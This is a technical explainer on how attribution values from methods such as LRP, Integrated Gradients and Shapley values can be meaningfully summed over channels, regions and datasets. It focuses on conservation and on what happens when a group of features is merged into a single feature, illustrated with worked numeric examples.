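# Meaningful aggregation of attribution values in explanations of model predictions

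## Attribution values and why people add them up

A machine-learning model takes in a list of numbers and outputs another number. For example, it might take in the brightness values of a photograph and output a score for the class "boat". An attribution method takes one such prediction and assigns each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for how much it contributed to the output. This number is called the feature's attribution value or, in many papers, its relevance. For an image, the values form a map of the same shape as the input, which software usually draws as a heatmap, with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it.

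Attribution values are hard to use one at a time because there are so many of them. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, one for each of the three colour channels in each pixel. People therefore add or average the values over a pixel's channels, a part of the picture or a whole dataset, and read the result as the contribution of that larger unit.

### Contribution and sensitivity

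Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of a prediction f(x) as a list of numbers, one per feature, each giving that feature's contribution relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. The definition leaves open what "contribution" means, which is hard to settle for a deep network but easy for a linear model. A linear model multiplies each feature xₚ by a fixed weight wₚ and adds up the products, so f(x) = Σ xₚwₚ. The natural attribution value of feature p is its term in this sum, xₚwₚ.

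Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with money. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂

Suppose the person puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The model predicts $115,000, of which the first investment contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000. (The paper gives the second contribution as $1,000, but this is a misprint, since its total is $115,000.) The weights rank the investments in the opposite order, because one more dollar adds $1.05 to the final capital if it goes into the first and $10 if it goes into the second. The contributions therefore show where the predicted capital comes from, while the weights are the better guide to where to put the next dollar.

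The weight here is a sensitivity, the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes. For a general model, the sensitivity is the partial derivative of the output with respect to the feature, or gradient. Early papers did not always distinguish sensitivity from contribution. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, also reason from a linear model, but they conclude that the size of the weight alone defines a pixel's importance. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object that this ignores whether the feature is present. In their example, a network classifies a picture as "scooter", and the sensitivity map highlights stretches of empty street. The score is sensitive to those pixels, since painting something like a motorbike there would raise it, but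 the empty street is not part of the reason this picture got its score. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a car detector to explain that sensitivity analysis answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than what makes it a car.

A simulation in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) shows the same difference. Koenen and Wright trained a neural network on 2,000 cases generated from a known formula, Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, and then computed attributions for 1,000 test cases. The gradients for X₁, X₂ and X₄ were close to one in every test case, regardless of the feature values. When they multiplied the gradients by the feature values, the results rose and fell with the features, as a contribution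 should.

A contribution is always measured against a baseline. With a baseline value bₚ for each feature, the linear formula becomes wₚ(xₚ − bₚ), which Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, call the canonical attribution for linear models. The choice of baseline can change the contributions a good deal. In the money example, if the baseline is an investor who put $100,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second, the contributions are $0 and $10,000, and the ranking flips. In Koenen and Wright's simulation, X₂ has a mean of 2, so its average contribution is 2 with a baseline of zero and 0 with a baseline at its mean.

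The terms "local" and "global" are used inconsistently in this area. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" and contributions "global". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) does the reverse, calling the weight wₚ the global attribution of a linear model and wₚxₚ the local one. Many other authors use "local" for anything about a single prediction and "global" for anything about a whole dataset. The terms "contribution" and "sensitivity" avoid this ambiguity.

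### The argument from units

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, distinguish sensitivities from contributions by their units. A sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in units of output. The distinction matters for addition because only quantities in the same unit can be added.

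Suppose a linear model predicts how many bicycles a city rents out in a day (the numbers here are invented). Each extra degree Celsius adds 50 rentals, and each extra km/h of wind removes 12. Today it is 20 degrees against a baseline of 10, and the wind blows at 25 km/h against a baseline of 15. Temperature therefore contributes +500 rentals and wind −120. Together they contribute +380 rentals, a number the rental company would understand. The two gradients, 50 rentals per degree and −12 rentals per km/h, have no meaningful sum. Adding them gives 38, which drops to about 16 if temperature is measured in Fahrenheit, though neither the model nor the weather has changed. The contribution of temperature stays at +500 rentals, because its gradient falls to about 27.8 rentals per degree while the difference from the baseline grows to 18 degrees.

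The baseline must be subtracted for the attribution to be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Without subtraction, the product of weight and value is 1,000 rentals in Celsius (50 times 20) and about 1,889 in Fahrenheit (27.8 times 68), because the two scales have different zero points. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, make this requirement an axiom called affine scale invariance, under which changing a feature's unit or zero point must not change its attribution. The reason, according to *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021), is that pounds are no more or less justified than kilograms.

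The objection to adding gradients is weaker for images, because all pixel values share one scale. The sum of the gradients over a patch of an image is the rate at which the score rises if the whole patch gets brighter by the same small amount. Squared gradients add up to the squared length of the whole gradient, which is why Montavon and colleagues count sensitivity analysis among the methods whose scores can be pooled. However, these sums still measure sensitivity rather than contribution to the score.

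### Six ways to get the numbers

Outside linear models there is no agreed formula, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods. Six of them come up again and again.

- **Gradient.** This is the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which Simonyan and colleagues applied to image classifiers. It measures sensitivity.
- **Gradient times input.** The method multiplies that derivative by the value of the feature, by analogy with weight times value in a linear model.
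- **Occlusion.** One covers a feature or a patch, or sets it to a baseline value, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to find out which parts of a scene matter to a classifier.
- **Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues take the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiply it by the feature's distance from the baseline.
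- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** The procedure starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. In the basic rule each neuron splits what it receives among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each of them fed in.
- **Shapley values.** Starting from the baseline, one switches the features to their actual values one after another and notes how much the output changes at each step. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over every possible order.

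On a linear model with a baseline of zero, all of these methods except the plain gradient give the same values. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the version of LRP they study all give feature p the value wₚxₚ. Shapley values do too, because a feature in a linear model contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added.

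In other cases, the methods give different values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though the feature raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, and multiplies that average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 to get 1. In another of their examples, the model returns the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is always the smaller one on the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the output depends only on it. Shapley values give each number one half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring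 either answer is somewhat subjective. Occlusion gives each number 1, because setting either to zero reduces the output to zero, so its values add up to 2 although the model's output is 1.

The trouble comes from interaction, an effect on the output that depends on several features together. Butler and colleagues note that when features interact, one can still compute an attribution value for each feature but cannot detect the interaction from those values alone.

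### Where people add

A pixel in a colour image has red, green and blue values, and an attribution method returns a number for each. Montavon and colleagues recommend summing the three numbers into one score for the pixel, which is what most heatmaps show. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that grades the severity of diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the heatmap concentrated on a few pixels that seem to be lesions. *Expresso-AI* (2026), on models that diagnose depression from video, does the same for every pixel of every frame. Satellite images have more channels, up to 13 in the data of *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (Ma, Yang and Townsend, 2026), and people sum their attributions in two ways. The sum over all channels at one position indicates where the evidence lies, and the sum over all positions in one channel indicates how much the model relies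 on that band of the spectrum.

Adding up pixel scores over part of an image gives a region total, the sum over a chosen set of features. Samek and colleagues report a study that added up LRP scores inside and outside the box around the labelled object, for the 20 categories of a standard image collection, to see how much a network relies on context. Most of the relevance fell inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, but much more of it fell outside for chairs and sofas. A region can also be a set of features in other kinds of data, such as the atoms and atom pairs of a molecule. Sundararajan and colleagues explain a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, and for one molecule they report that pairs of bonded atoms account for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. By subtraction, the single atoms account for the remaining 57%.

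Researchers also work with regions because attribution values for single pixels are noisy and shift from one training run to the next. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), which tests whether models rely on spurious cues, therefore pools pixels into blocks and ranks the blocks before making comparisons across a dataset.

Each attribution value describes one sample, meaning a single input such as an image or a person's record, but people who build or audit a model mostly want to know what it relies on in general. They therefore combine values from many samples. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg et al., 2019) argues that many explanations of single predictions, taken together, give a detailed picture of the whole model. A common summary is a bar chart. The documentation for the bar plot in SHAP, a widely used software library for Shapley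 values, uses a model that predicts from census data whether an adult earned more than $50,000 a year. The length of each bar is the average absolute attribution value of one feature over all the given samples.

Some summaries combine the second and third steps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into named segments, takes the mean attribution in each, and averages over images. In a controlled test with watermarked pictures, the watermark had the highest value at 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for "mane" and 0.0013 for "hooves". Findings like this make the practice attractive because a reader can see from three numbers that a classifier relies heavily on something unrelated to the animal.

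*Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019) uses a different kind of averaging, which combines the maps that several methods produce for the same image.

### What a sum needs

Any list of numbers can be added up, even a list of telephone numbers, so being able to compute these sums doesn't make them meaningful. A common unit rules out only one way for a total to be meaningless. There is also more than one way to combine the values. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colours. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) considers the vector of channel scores at one position inside an image network and compares the plain sum, the sum of absolute values and the sum of the positive scores only, which can give different results.

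The same rule can also yield different kinds of quantity depending on the method. Ma and colleagues design their method so that the channel scores at a position add up exactly to the change in the class score when the baseline replaces that position. Adding up Integrated Gradients values over the same channels carries no such guarantee. Integrated Gradients guarantees that all its values together add up to the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline, but the total over one region need not equal the change in the output when the baseline replaces that region. With some other methods, including occlusion, a region total can also differ from the value that the same method would give the region as a single feature. What must be true of a model, a method and a way of grouping features for the sum to be a fact about the model?

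## Conservation: the parts sum to the prediction

The answer most papers give is a condition on the grand total: the attribution values of all the features must sum to the model's output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, use LRP to study what image classifiers and game-playing networks rely on, and they state this condition in an appendix. If Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p, they require

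Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

and call this the conservation property. Suppose one then cuts the image into regions so that every pixel lies in exactly one of them (a partition). The region totals then also sum to f(x). Lapuschkin and colleagues call this the aggregation property. They rely on it to plot how much relevance falls at each height of a game screen as the game goes on, and to merge a pixel's red, green and blue relevances into one score.

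Grouping pixels into regions doesn't change the sum of their attribution values. Under conservation, that sum equals the prediction (or, over a dataset, the sum of the predictions). Each region's total is then a part of the prediction, in the same unit, and the region totals add up to the whole prediction. If regions overlap, the pixels they share are counted twice and the totals no longer add up to the prediction. Conservation doesn't establish whether each region's total is the right size.

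### Origin and other names

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP with a stricter version of the condition. They require the relevances to have the same sum in every layer of the network, from the output back to the pixels. They define LRP by such constraints rather than by one formula, so many procedures qualify. They warn that a decomposition satisfying the condition is not unique and may not be meaningful. A year later, Samek and colleagues made the equation the definition of a decomposition. They add that a good decomposition must also meet other criteria, such as a sensible ratio of positive to negative scores.

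The same requirement has several names. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treat conservation, completeness and efficiency as synonyms. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that split a prediction into one number per feature, and five of the 17 axioms in their catalogue are versions of this one:

- efficiency, for Shapley values;
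- local accuracy, for SHAP;
- completeness, for Integrated Gradients;
- summation-to-delta, for DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through a network;
- layer-wise conservation, for LRP.

Many of the other axioms concern how a method divides the total. Symmetry requires equal values for interchangeable features, and the dummy axiom requires zero for a feature that never changes the output. Shapley's 1953 theorem uses both, along with efficiency and linearity, to determine a unique set of values, since efficiency alone allows many.

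### Which total

LRP distributes the output f(x) across the input features, while Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values distribute the difference f(x) − f(baseline). SHAP lists the baseline output as a separate term, and its values sum to f(x) when that term is included. Gradient times input sums to f(x) only in certain networks, and the plain gradient and occlusion guarantee neither total. Sarpong and Commey write that LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all preserve the difference, but their own formula for LRP has f(x) as the total.

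The contributions sum to the prediction itself only if the model outputs zero at the baseline. In the bicycle example, temperature contributed +500 rentals and wind −120. If the model predicts 600 rentals for the baseline day, it predicts 980 for today, and the contributions sum to the difference of 380. The contribution of temperature is then 51% of the prediction but 132% of the difference, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which total it refers to.

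When a method distributes f(x) itself, an output of zero serves as the baseline. Bach and colleagues assume that zero means the greatest uncertainty about whether the object is present, so they subtract 0.5 from the output of a model that predicts probabilities. A probability of 0.9 then leaves 0.4 to distribute.

The choice of baseline can also change how the total is divided among the inputs without changing the total. Sarpong and Commey consider a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1. The model outputs 0 at both baselines and 1 at the input, so the attributions sum to 1 in both cases.

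### Why the values sum to the total

In LRP, the argument takes one layer at a time. Suppose neuron j has already received relevance Rⱼ, and let zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ be the amount that neuron i in the layer below fed into it. The basic rule passes neuron i the fraction zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ of Rⱼ, where the sum in the denominator runs over all the neurons that feed j. Added up over i, these fractions make 1, so neuron j hands on exactly what it received:

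Σᵢ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ = Rⱼ

The same holds for every neuron in the upper layer, so the two layers have the same total. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives Σₚ Rₚ = f(x).

This proof holds whatever zᵢⱼ stands for, as long as the denominator is not zero. Lapuschkin and colleagues write the rule with an unspecified measure of contribution qᵢⱼ in place of zᵢⱼ, and the fractions still sum to 1. LRP therefore has a family of rules that all conserve relevance.

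For Integrated Gradients, let b be the baseline and follow the output along the straight line from b to x, g(t) = f(b + t(x − b)). By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ

where the derivatives are those at the point b + t(x − b). Integrating the left side from t = 0 to t = 1 gives f(x) − f(b). Integrating the right side gives one term per feature, and each term is that feature's Integrated Gradients value. The argument works for any smooth path from b to x, so completeness does not single out the straight line either. In practice, software replaces the integral with a finite sum, which makes the match approximate. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, use 50 steps.

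### One neuron, many answers

A single neuron is enough to show how much conservation leaves open. Take

f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At the input (1, 1, 1) the three features feed in 2, 1 and −1, and the output is 2. The table gives seven ways to divide this 2: six possible LRP rules, and the Shapley value with a baseline of zero.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum | Region {x₁, x₂} |
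|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Positive-only rule | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1) | 8/3 | 4/3 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Squared weights | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 5/3 |
| Absolute contributions | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 3/2 |
| Uniform split | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Shapley value | 11/6 | 5/6 | −2/3 | 2 | 8/3 |

The positive-only rule ignores x₃, because it pulls the output down, and divides the 2 between the other features in the ratio 2:1. The alpha-beta rule doubles those positive shares and gives x₃ the full output with a minus sign. Samek and colleagues report that this setting gives sharp heatmaps and lets evidence against the class appear as negative relevance. (Bach and colleagues would write it as α = 2, β = −1, since their formula adds the negative part instead of subtracting it.)

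All seven rows sum to 2, but the total of the region {x₁, x₂} runs from 4/3 to 4. The region's total could be any number t, as long as the remaining feature gets 2 − t. Conservation is one equation for all the features together, so it fixes the grand total but leaves the total of every smaller region open. Ancona and colleagues' sensitivity-n is a stricter condition, which requires the total of every set of n features to equal the effect of removing that set.

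Some rows are poor explanations. Bach and colleagues use the rule with absolute contributions as a counterexample. It gives every feature the same sign as the prediction, so x₃ appears to support an output that it in fact lowers. They call this unrealistic for many classification problems.

The uniform split is even worse, because it gives each of d features f(x)/d regardless of how the model uses them. On an image, a region that covers 30% of the pixels would get 30% of the score, whether it showed the animal or the sky. The split satisfies conservation exactly, but a region's total depends only on its area.

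LRP still uses the uniform split at single neurons, where it is called the "flat" rule. Lapuschkin and colleagues use the flat rule or squared weights in the lowest layers of their game-playing networks. The black background of a game screen has pixel values of zero, so a rule based on xᵢwᵢⱼ would give it no relevance. The choice of rule in the lowest layer therefore determines whether the background's region total is zero, but it doesn't change the grand total.

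### Where relevance leaks

The proof for LRP assumed that a neuron's input comes only from other neurons. Most neurons also have a bias, a learned constant added to the input. If the example neuron has a bias of −1, then f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1) and the output at (1, 1, 1) is 1. The simplest rule in the 2015 paper divides each contribution by the neuron's whole input, including the bias. That input is now 1, so the features again get 2, 1 and −1, which sum to 2, twice the output. Bach and colleagues show that, in general, a neuron with relevance Rⱼ, bias bⱼ and whole input zⱼ passes on Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), so the bias absorbs or adds relevance depending on its sign.

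There are several ways to restore the sum:

- Spread the missing −1 evenly over the features, which gives 5/3, 2/3 and −4/3.
- Leave the bias out of the denominator, as the formula of Lapuschkin and colleagues does, which gives 1, 1/2 and −1/2. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same values here, because the neuron outputs zero for the first half of the path.
- Keep 2, 1 and −1 and list the bias as a separate entry of −1.

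Each of these accounts sums to 1, but the region {x₁, x₂} totals 7/3, 3/2 or 3. Conservation therefore does not determine how to repair the leak either. Mehri and colleagues base their theory on separate entries for biases. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) also assigns relevance to the network's weights. The sum is then exact, but it includes more than the input's relevances.

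Another leak comes from the stabiliser ε, a number usually added to the denominator of the basic rule to keep it away from zero. Without it, the rule divides by a number close to zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and its inputs contribute 2, 1 and −2.99. The denominator is 0.01, so the rule assigns the inputs relevances of 200, 100 and −299. These sum to 1, as they should, but are too large to read as contributions. With ε = 1, the relevances are about 1.98, 0.99 and −2.96. These sizes are reasonable, but they sum to about 0.01, so 99% of the relevance is lost. A larger stabiliser absorbs more relevance.

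Skip connections raise a different problem. In a residual network (ResNet), a shortcut carries a signal around a block of layers and adds it to the block's output. When relevance reaches this junction, LRP has to divide it between the shortcut and the block. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) divides it in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two signals. If the shortcut delivers 3, the block delivers −1 and the junction has relevance 2, the shortcut gets 1.5 and the block 0.5. The basic LRP rule would give 3 and −1, and an even split would give 1 and 1, so all three methods conserve the total of 2.

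To check their implementation, Otsuki and colleagues ran a 50-layer ResNet on 100 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They summed the relevances separately at the pixels, before the first residual block and before the last one. For every image, all three sums matched the predicted probability of the class. The rules conserve relevance by construction, so this mainly tests the code, but the test is useful because a single layer without a proper rule can make the sums wrong.

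Otsuki and colleagues found that the raw relevances clustered in irrelevant places, so the method rounds them into eight bins before displaying the final map. This rounding does not guarantee that the sum is preserved. It did raise the map's score from 0.376 to 0.510 in a perturbation test, which adds or deletes pixels in order of their attribution and tracks the class probability. The choice of split also affected the score. The proportional split scored 0.545 and an even split 0.517, although both conserve the sum exactly.

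### Conservation in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, break conservation in ways that older networks did not. The reason is easiest to see with gradient times input. Its attributions sum to the rate at which the output grows when all features are scaled up by the same percentage. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the sum is f(x). For a product of two features, the sum is twice the output. At 3 × 4 = 12, for example, each feature gets 12 and the sum is 24. For a quotient, the sum is zero because scaling both features equally leaves the output unchanged. At 12 / 4 = 3, the features get 3 and −3. Mehri and colleagues prove both results, for products and quotients, in general, counting biases as features.

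Transformers contain many products and quotients. An attention head computes weighted averages of the vectors that represent words or image patches (tokens), and the weights also depend on those vectors. LayerNorm, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, subtracts their mean and divides by their spread. Ali and colleagues show that gradient times input carries only the fraction ε / (ε + variance) of the relevance back through a LayerNorm, where ε is a small constant in the layer's formula. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about 1/100,000 of the relevance remains. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that LRP therefore needs new rules for products and normalisation layers.

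Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants during the backward pass. The layers then behave like linear ones and the sum is correct again, but tokens get no relevance for their part in setting the attention weights. Mehri and colleagues show that the credit for a product can be divided between its two factors using any two numbers that sum to 1. The 12 in the example can be split 6 and 6, or 12 and 0. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), published LRP rules for transformers differ in how they make this split. Some send all relevance through the vectors that the attention head averages, while a variant called AttnLRP also sends some through the computation of the weights.

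Transformers also receive information about the position of each word. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that, in models that add this information at the input, the relevances of the words in a sentence do not sum to the output if one leaves out the relevance of their positions.

Newer work varies in how strictly it requires conservation. *LIG* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients inside each layer of a transformer and relies on completeness at the boundaries between modules, as LRP relies on conservation. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) measures the gap between the summed attributions and the output rather than adopting conservation as an axiom. Its normalised residual is 0.73, against 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for the plain gradient.

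The most detailed measurements come from Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, on image transformers that merge patches. They divide the sum of the pixel relevances by the class score, so a ratio of 1 means exact conservation. When they ran AttnLRP on these networks without rules for the merging layers, the ratio was 0.00 on four networks and 3.08 on the fifth. Their own method conserves relevance exactly between tokens inside the network, but some is still lost in the final step to the pixels, where the ratio lies between 0.13 and 0.77. (Their text gives the lower end as one sixth, but their results go down to 0.13.) At 0.13, most of the score is missing from the heatmap, and the map doesn't show which regions the missing part belongs to, so a region's total could be far too small or even have the wrong sign.

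### Good heatmaps without conservation

Methods that violate conservation often do well in tests, which suggests that conservation isn't essential to a good heatmap. An early example is a 2016 study of Fisher vector classifiers, an older kind of image model that works on numerical descriptions of many small patches. Researchers compared LRP rules by replacing patch descriptions with random but plausible ones, in order of relevance, and recording how far the class score fell. They replaced 10,000 descriptions per image, out of about 69,000 on average, and recorded 28,870 runs. The rule with a stabiliser performed best, even though it violates conservation, and they adopted it with ε = 100. It beat a rule based on absolute contributions, which loses no relevance but discards the signs. Lapuschkin and colleagues still used the stabilised rule for these classifiers in 2019.

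Defenders of conservation can reply that the result of such a test depends only on the order of the features. Multiplying every relevance by ten changes neither the order nor the test score, but it makes every region total ten times too large. The same is true of tests that check whether a heatmap points at the right object. In the experiments of Nishankar and colleagues, the AttnLRP maps that summed to zero or to three times the class score still had their highest pixel inside the object for 80% to 98% of images. Good results in these tests therefore don't justify trusting a region total or dropping the requirement that the sum be correct. The reply also implies that someone who only wants to rank pixels can do without conservation.

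A stronger argument for conservation is that enforcing it can also improve the ranking. Mehri and colleagues repaired the backward pass of a standard image transformer so that its layers conserve, and then deleted image patches in order of attribution. Averaged over four datasets, the repair raised the scores of all eight gradient-based methods they tried. Gradient times input improved only slightly, from 37.0 to 38.1, and got worse on X-ray images. XGradCAM+ improved the most, from 41.9 to 59.4. FullGrad+ had the best score after the repair, 62.8, although its values still do not in general sum to the output, because it adds up maps from every layer of the network. The ranking therefore probably improves because the repair removes distortions in the gradients, and the correct sum is a by-product.

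## Treating a region as a single feature

Conservation fixes only the sum over all features, so the total for a region needs a separate check. In the merging test, the features of a region are tied together so that they count as one feature, and the attribution method is run again. The value of the merged feature is then compared with the sum of the region's original attributions. If the two always agree, it makes no difference whether one adds up the pixel values afterwards or gives the region to the method as a unit.

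When a region is treated as a single feature, its Shapley value can differ from the sum of its features' separate values, even in a very small model. One example is f = x₁x₂x₃, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. The output stays at 0 until the last feature switches from 0 to 1, so the last feature in each order gets the whole output of 1. Each feature comes last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3, and the region {x₁, x₂} totals 2/3. If x₁ and x₂ are merged so that they switch together, only two orders remain. The pair comes last in one of them, so its value is 1/2. The value of x₃ rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although neither x₃ nor the model has changed. Both sets of values sum to 1, so a conservation check would not detect the difference.

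### Counting the members of an interaction

The gap comes from the way Shapley values divide interactions. Let v(S) be the output when the features in a set S have their actual values and all others are at the baseline. One can break the output into terms called Harsanyi dividends, one for each set of features. The dividend of a single feature is its effect on its own, v({1}) − v(∅). The dividend of a pair is the effect that remains after subtracting what each feature does alone:

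d({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

For a set T of any size, with |T| members, the formula is

d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S)

where the sum runs over all subsets S of T. The dividends of all non-empty sets add up to f(x) − f(baseline), and the Shapley value of a feature is the sum of its equal shares in them:

φᵢ = Σ d(T) / |T|, over all sets T that contain i

In the example, only the full set {x₁, x₂, x₃} has a non-zero dividend. This dividend equals 1, and each member gets a third of it.

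Merging leaves the size of the interaction alone but changes the number of members among whom the Shapley value divides it. For a region A, let m be the number of members of T inside A and r the number outside. Then

region total = Σ d(T) · m / (m + r)

merged value = Σ d(T) · 1 / (1 + r)

where both sums run over the sets T with at least one member in A. In the first formula, the region has m votes in each interaction. In the second it has one. Subtracting the two gives the gap for a single interaction:

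d(T) · r(m − 1) / ((m + r)(1 + r))

The gap is zero if all the interacting features lie inside the region (r = 0) or if only one of them does (m = 1). A gap therefore requires an interaction with at least two features inside the region and at least one outside. An interaction between two features that straddles the boundary causes no gap, because each side gets half of the dividend both before and after merging.

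### When the sum and the group value agree

In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) divide all the features into groups and compute Shapley values with the groups as players. They compare these values with the sums of the ordinary Shapley values of the features in each group. They define v(S) as the average prediction over all cases that share the known values of the features in S, rather than setting the removed features to a fixed baseline.

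They prove that the sum and the group value agree under two conditions:

- The model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, so no interaction crosses from one group to another.
- The groups are statistically independent of each other.

Each group's value is then its own function's value minus that function's average. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Jullum and colleagues admit that real cases rarely meet them.

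The second condition is needed because correlated features can produce a gap even in a model without interactions. Suppose the model returns x₃, and x₁ and x₂ are exact copies of x₃. The average of x₃ is 0 and its value for this prediction is 1. Any one of the three features is enough to determine the prediction, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit. Each feature therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the region {x₁, x₂} totals 2/3. If x₁ and x₂ are merged into a single feature, that feature gets 1/2. The copies create a three-way interaction in v, although the model uses only one feature.

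Jullum and colleagues measured the gaps by simulating ten normally distributed features, dividing them into three or five groups, and explaining 100 test cases for several models. Products of two features from different groups did not increase the gap in their linear model, as the dividend formula predicts. Stronger correlation between the features did increase it, even without any products. When they fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups, the gap stayed small while the correlation between groups was weak, so it helps to put strongly correlated features in the same group.

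One reported result does not fit the formula. The gap reported for a non-linear model is large even with independent features, but every interaction in that model involves only two features, so the gap should be zero. The reported gap probably comes from the simulation, not from merging.

### Integrated Gradients passes

Integrated Gradients changes features gradually instead of switching them on, so merging them needs a more exact definition. Let the merged feature be a number t that moves its members together from their baseline values at t = 0 to their actual values at t = 1. In the example, x₁ and x₂ both equal t, so the model becomes t²x₃.

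On the straight line from baseline to input, t and x₃ both equal s, which rises from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to t is 2tx₃ = 2s², which averages 2/3 over the line. The derivative with respect to x₃ is t² = s², which averages 1/3. Before merging, the derivative for each of the three features was also s², so each received 1/3. The merged feature therefore receives 2/3, the same as the total for the two features it replaced, and x₃ still receives 1/3.

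The proof for any differentiable model, region A and baseline b takes two lines. The first is the chain rule, and the second integrates it along the path:

∂f/∂t = Σ (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ, over the features i in A

∫ (∂f/∂t) ds = Σ (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫ (∂f/∂xᵢ) ds

The left side of the second line is the Integrated Gradients value of t, which changes by 1, and the right side is the region total. Gradient times input passes for the same reason, but it uses the derivative at the input instead of the average derivative.

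Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions for x₁x₂x₃ but differ after the merge. If the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a cube, Shapley values average over the paths along the edges, where one feature changes at a time, while Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) prove in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the two methods agree for every input and baseline only if the model is a sum of terms that are each either a function of a single variable or a product in which no variable has a power above 1. The product x₁x₂x₃ meets this condition, but merging turns it into t²x₃, which fails because t is squared and multiplied by another variable.

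*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that, for products of powers, Integrated Gradients divides the output among the inputs in proportion to their exponents, while Shapley values divide it equally. In the paper's example, F = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ and both inputs are 2 above the baseline. Integrated Gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to x₁, while Shapley values attribute half, an equal split that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call naive "given the structure of F". The exponent can be read as the number of features merged into one, since a product of 100 features becomes x₁¹⁰⁰ when they are all set equal to x₁.

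The two methods also converge when features are split instead of merged. One can divide each feature's change into many small steps and average over random orders of all the steps. As the steps get smaller, the paths concentrate around the straight line from the baseline to the input, and for reasonably smooth models the result approaches Integrated Gradients.

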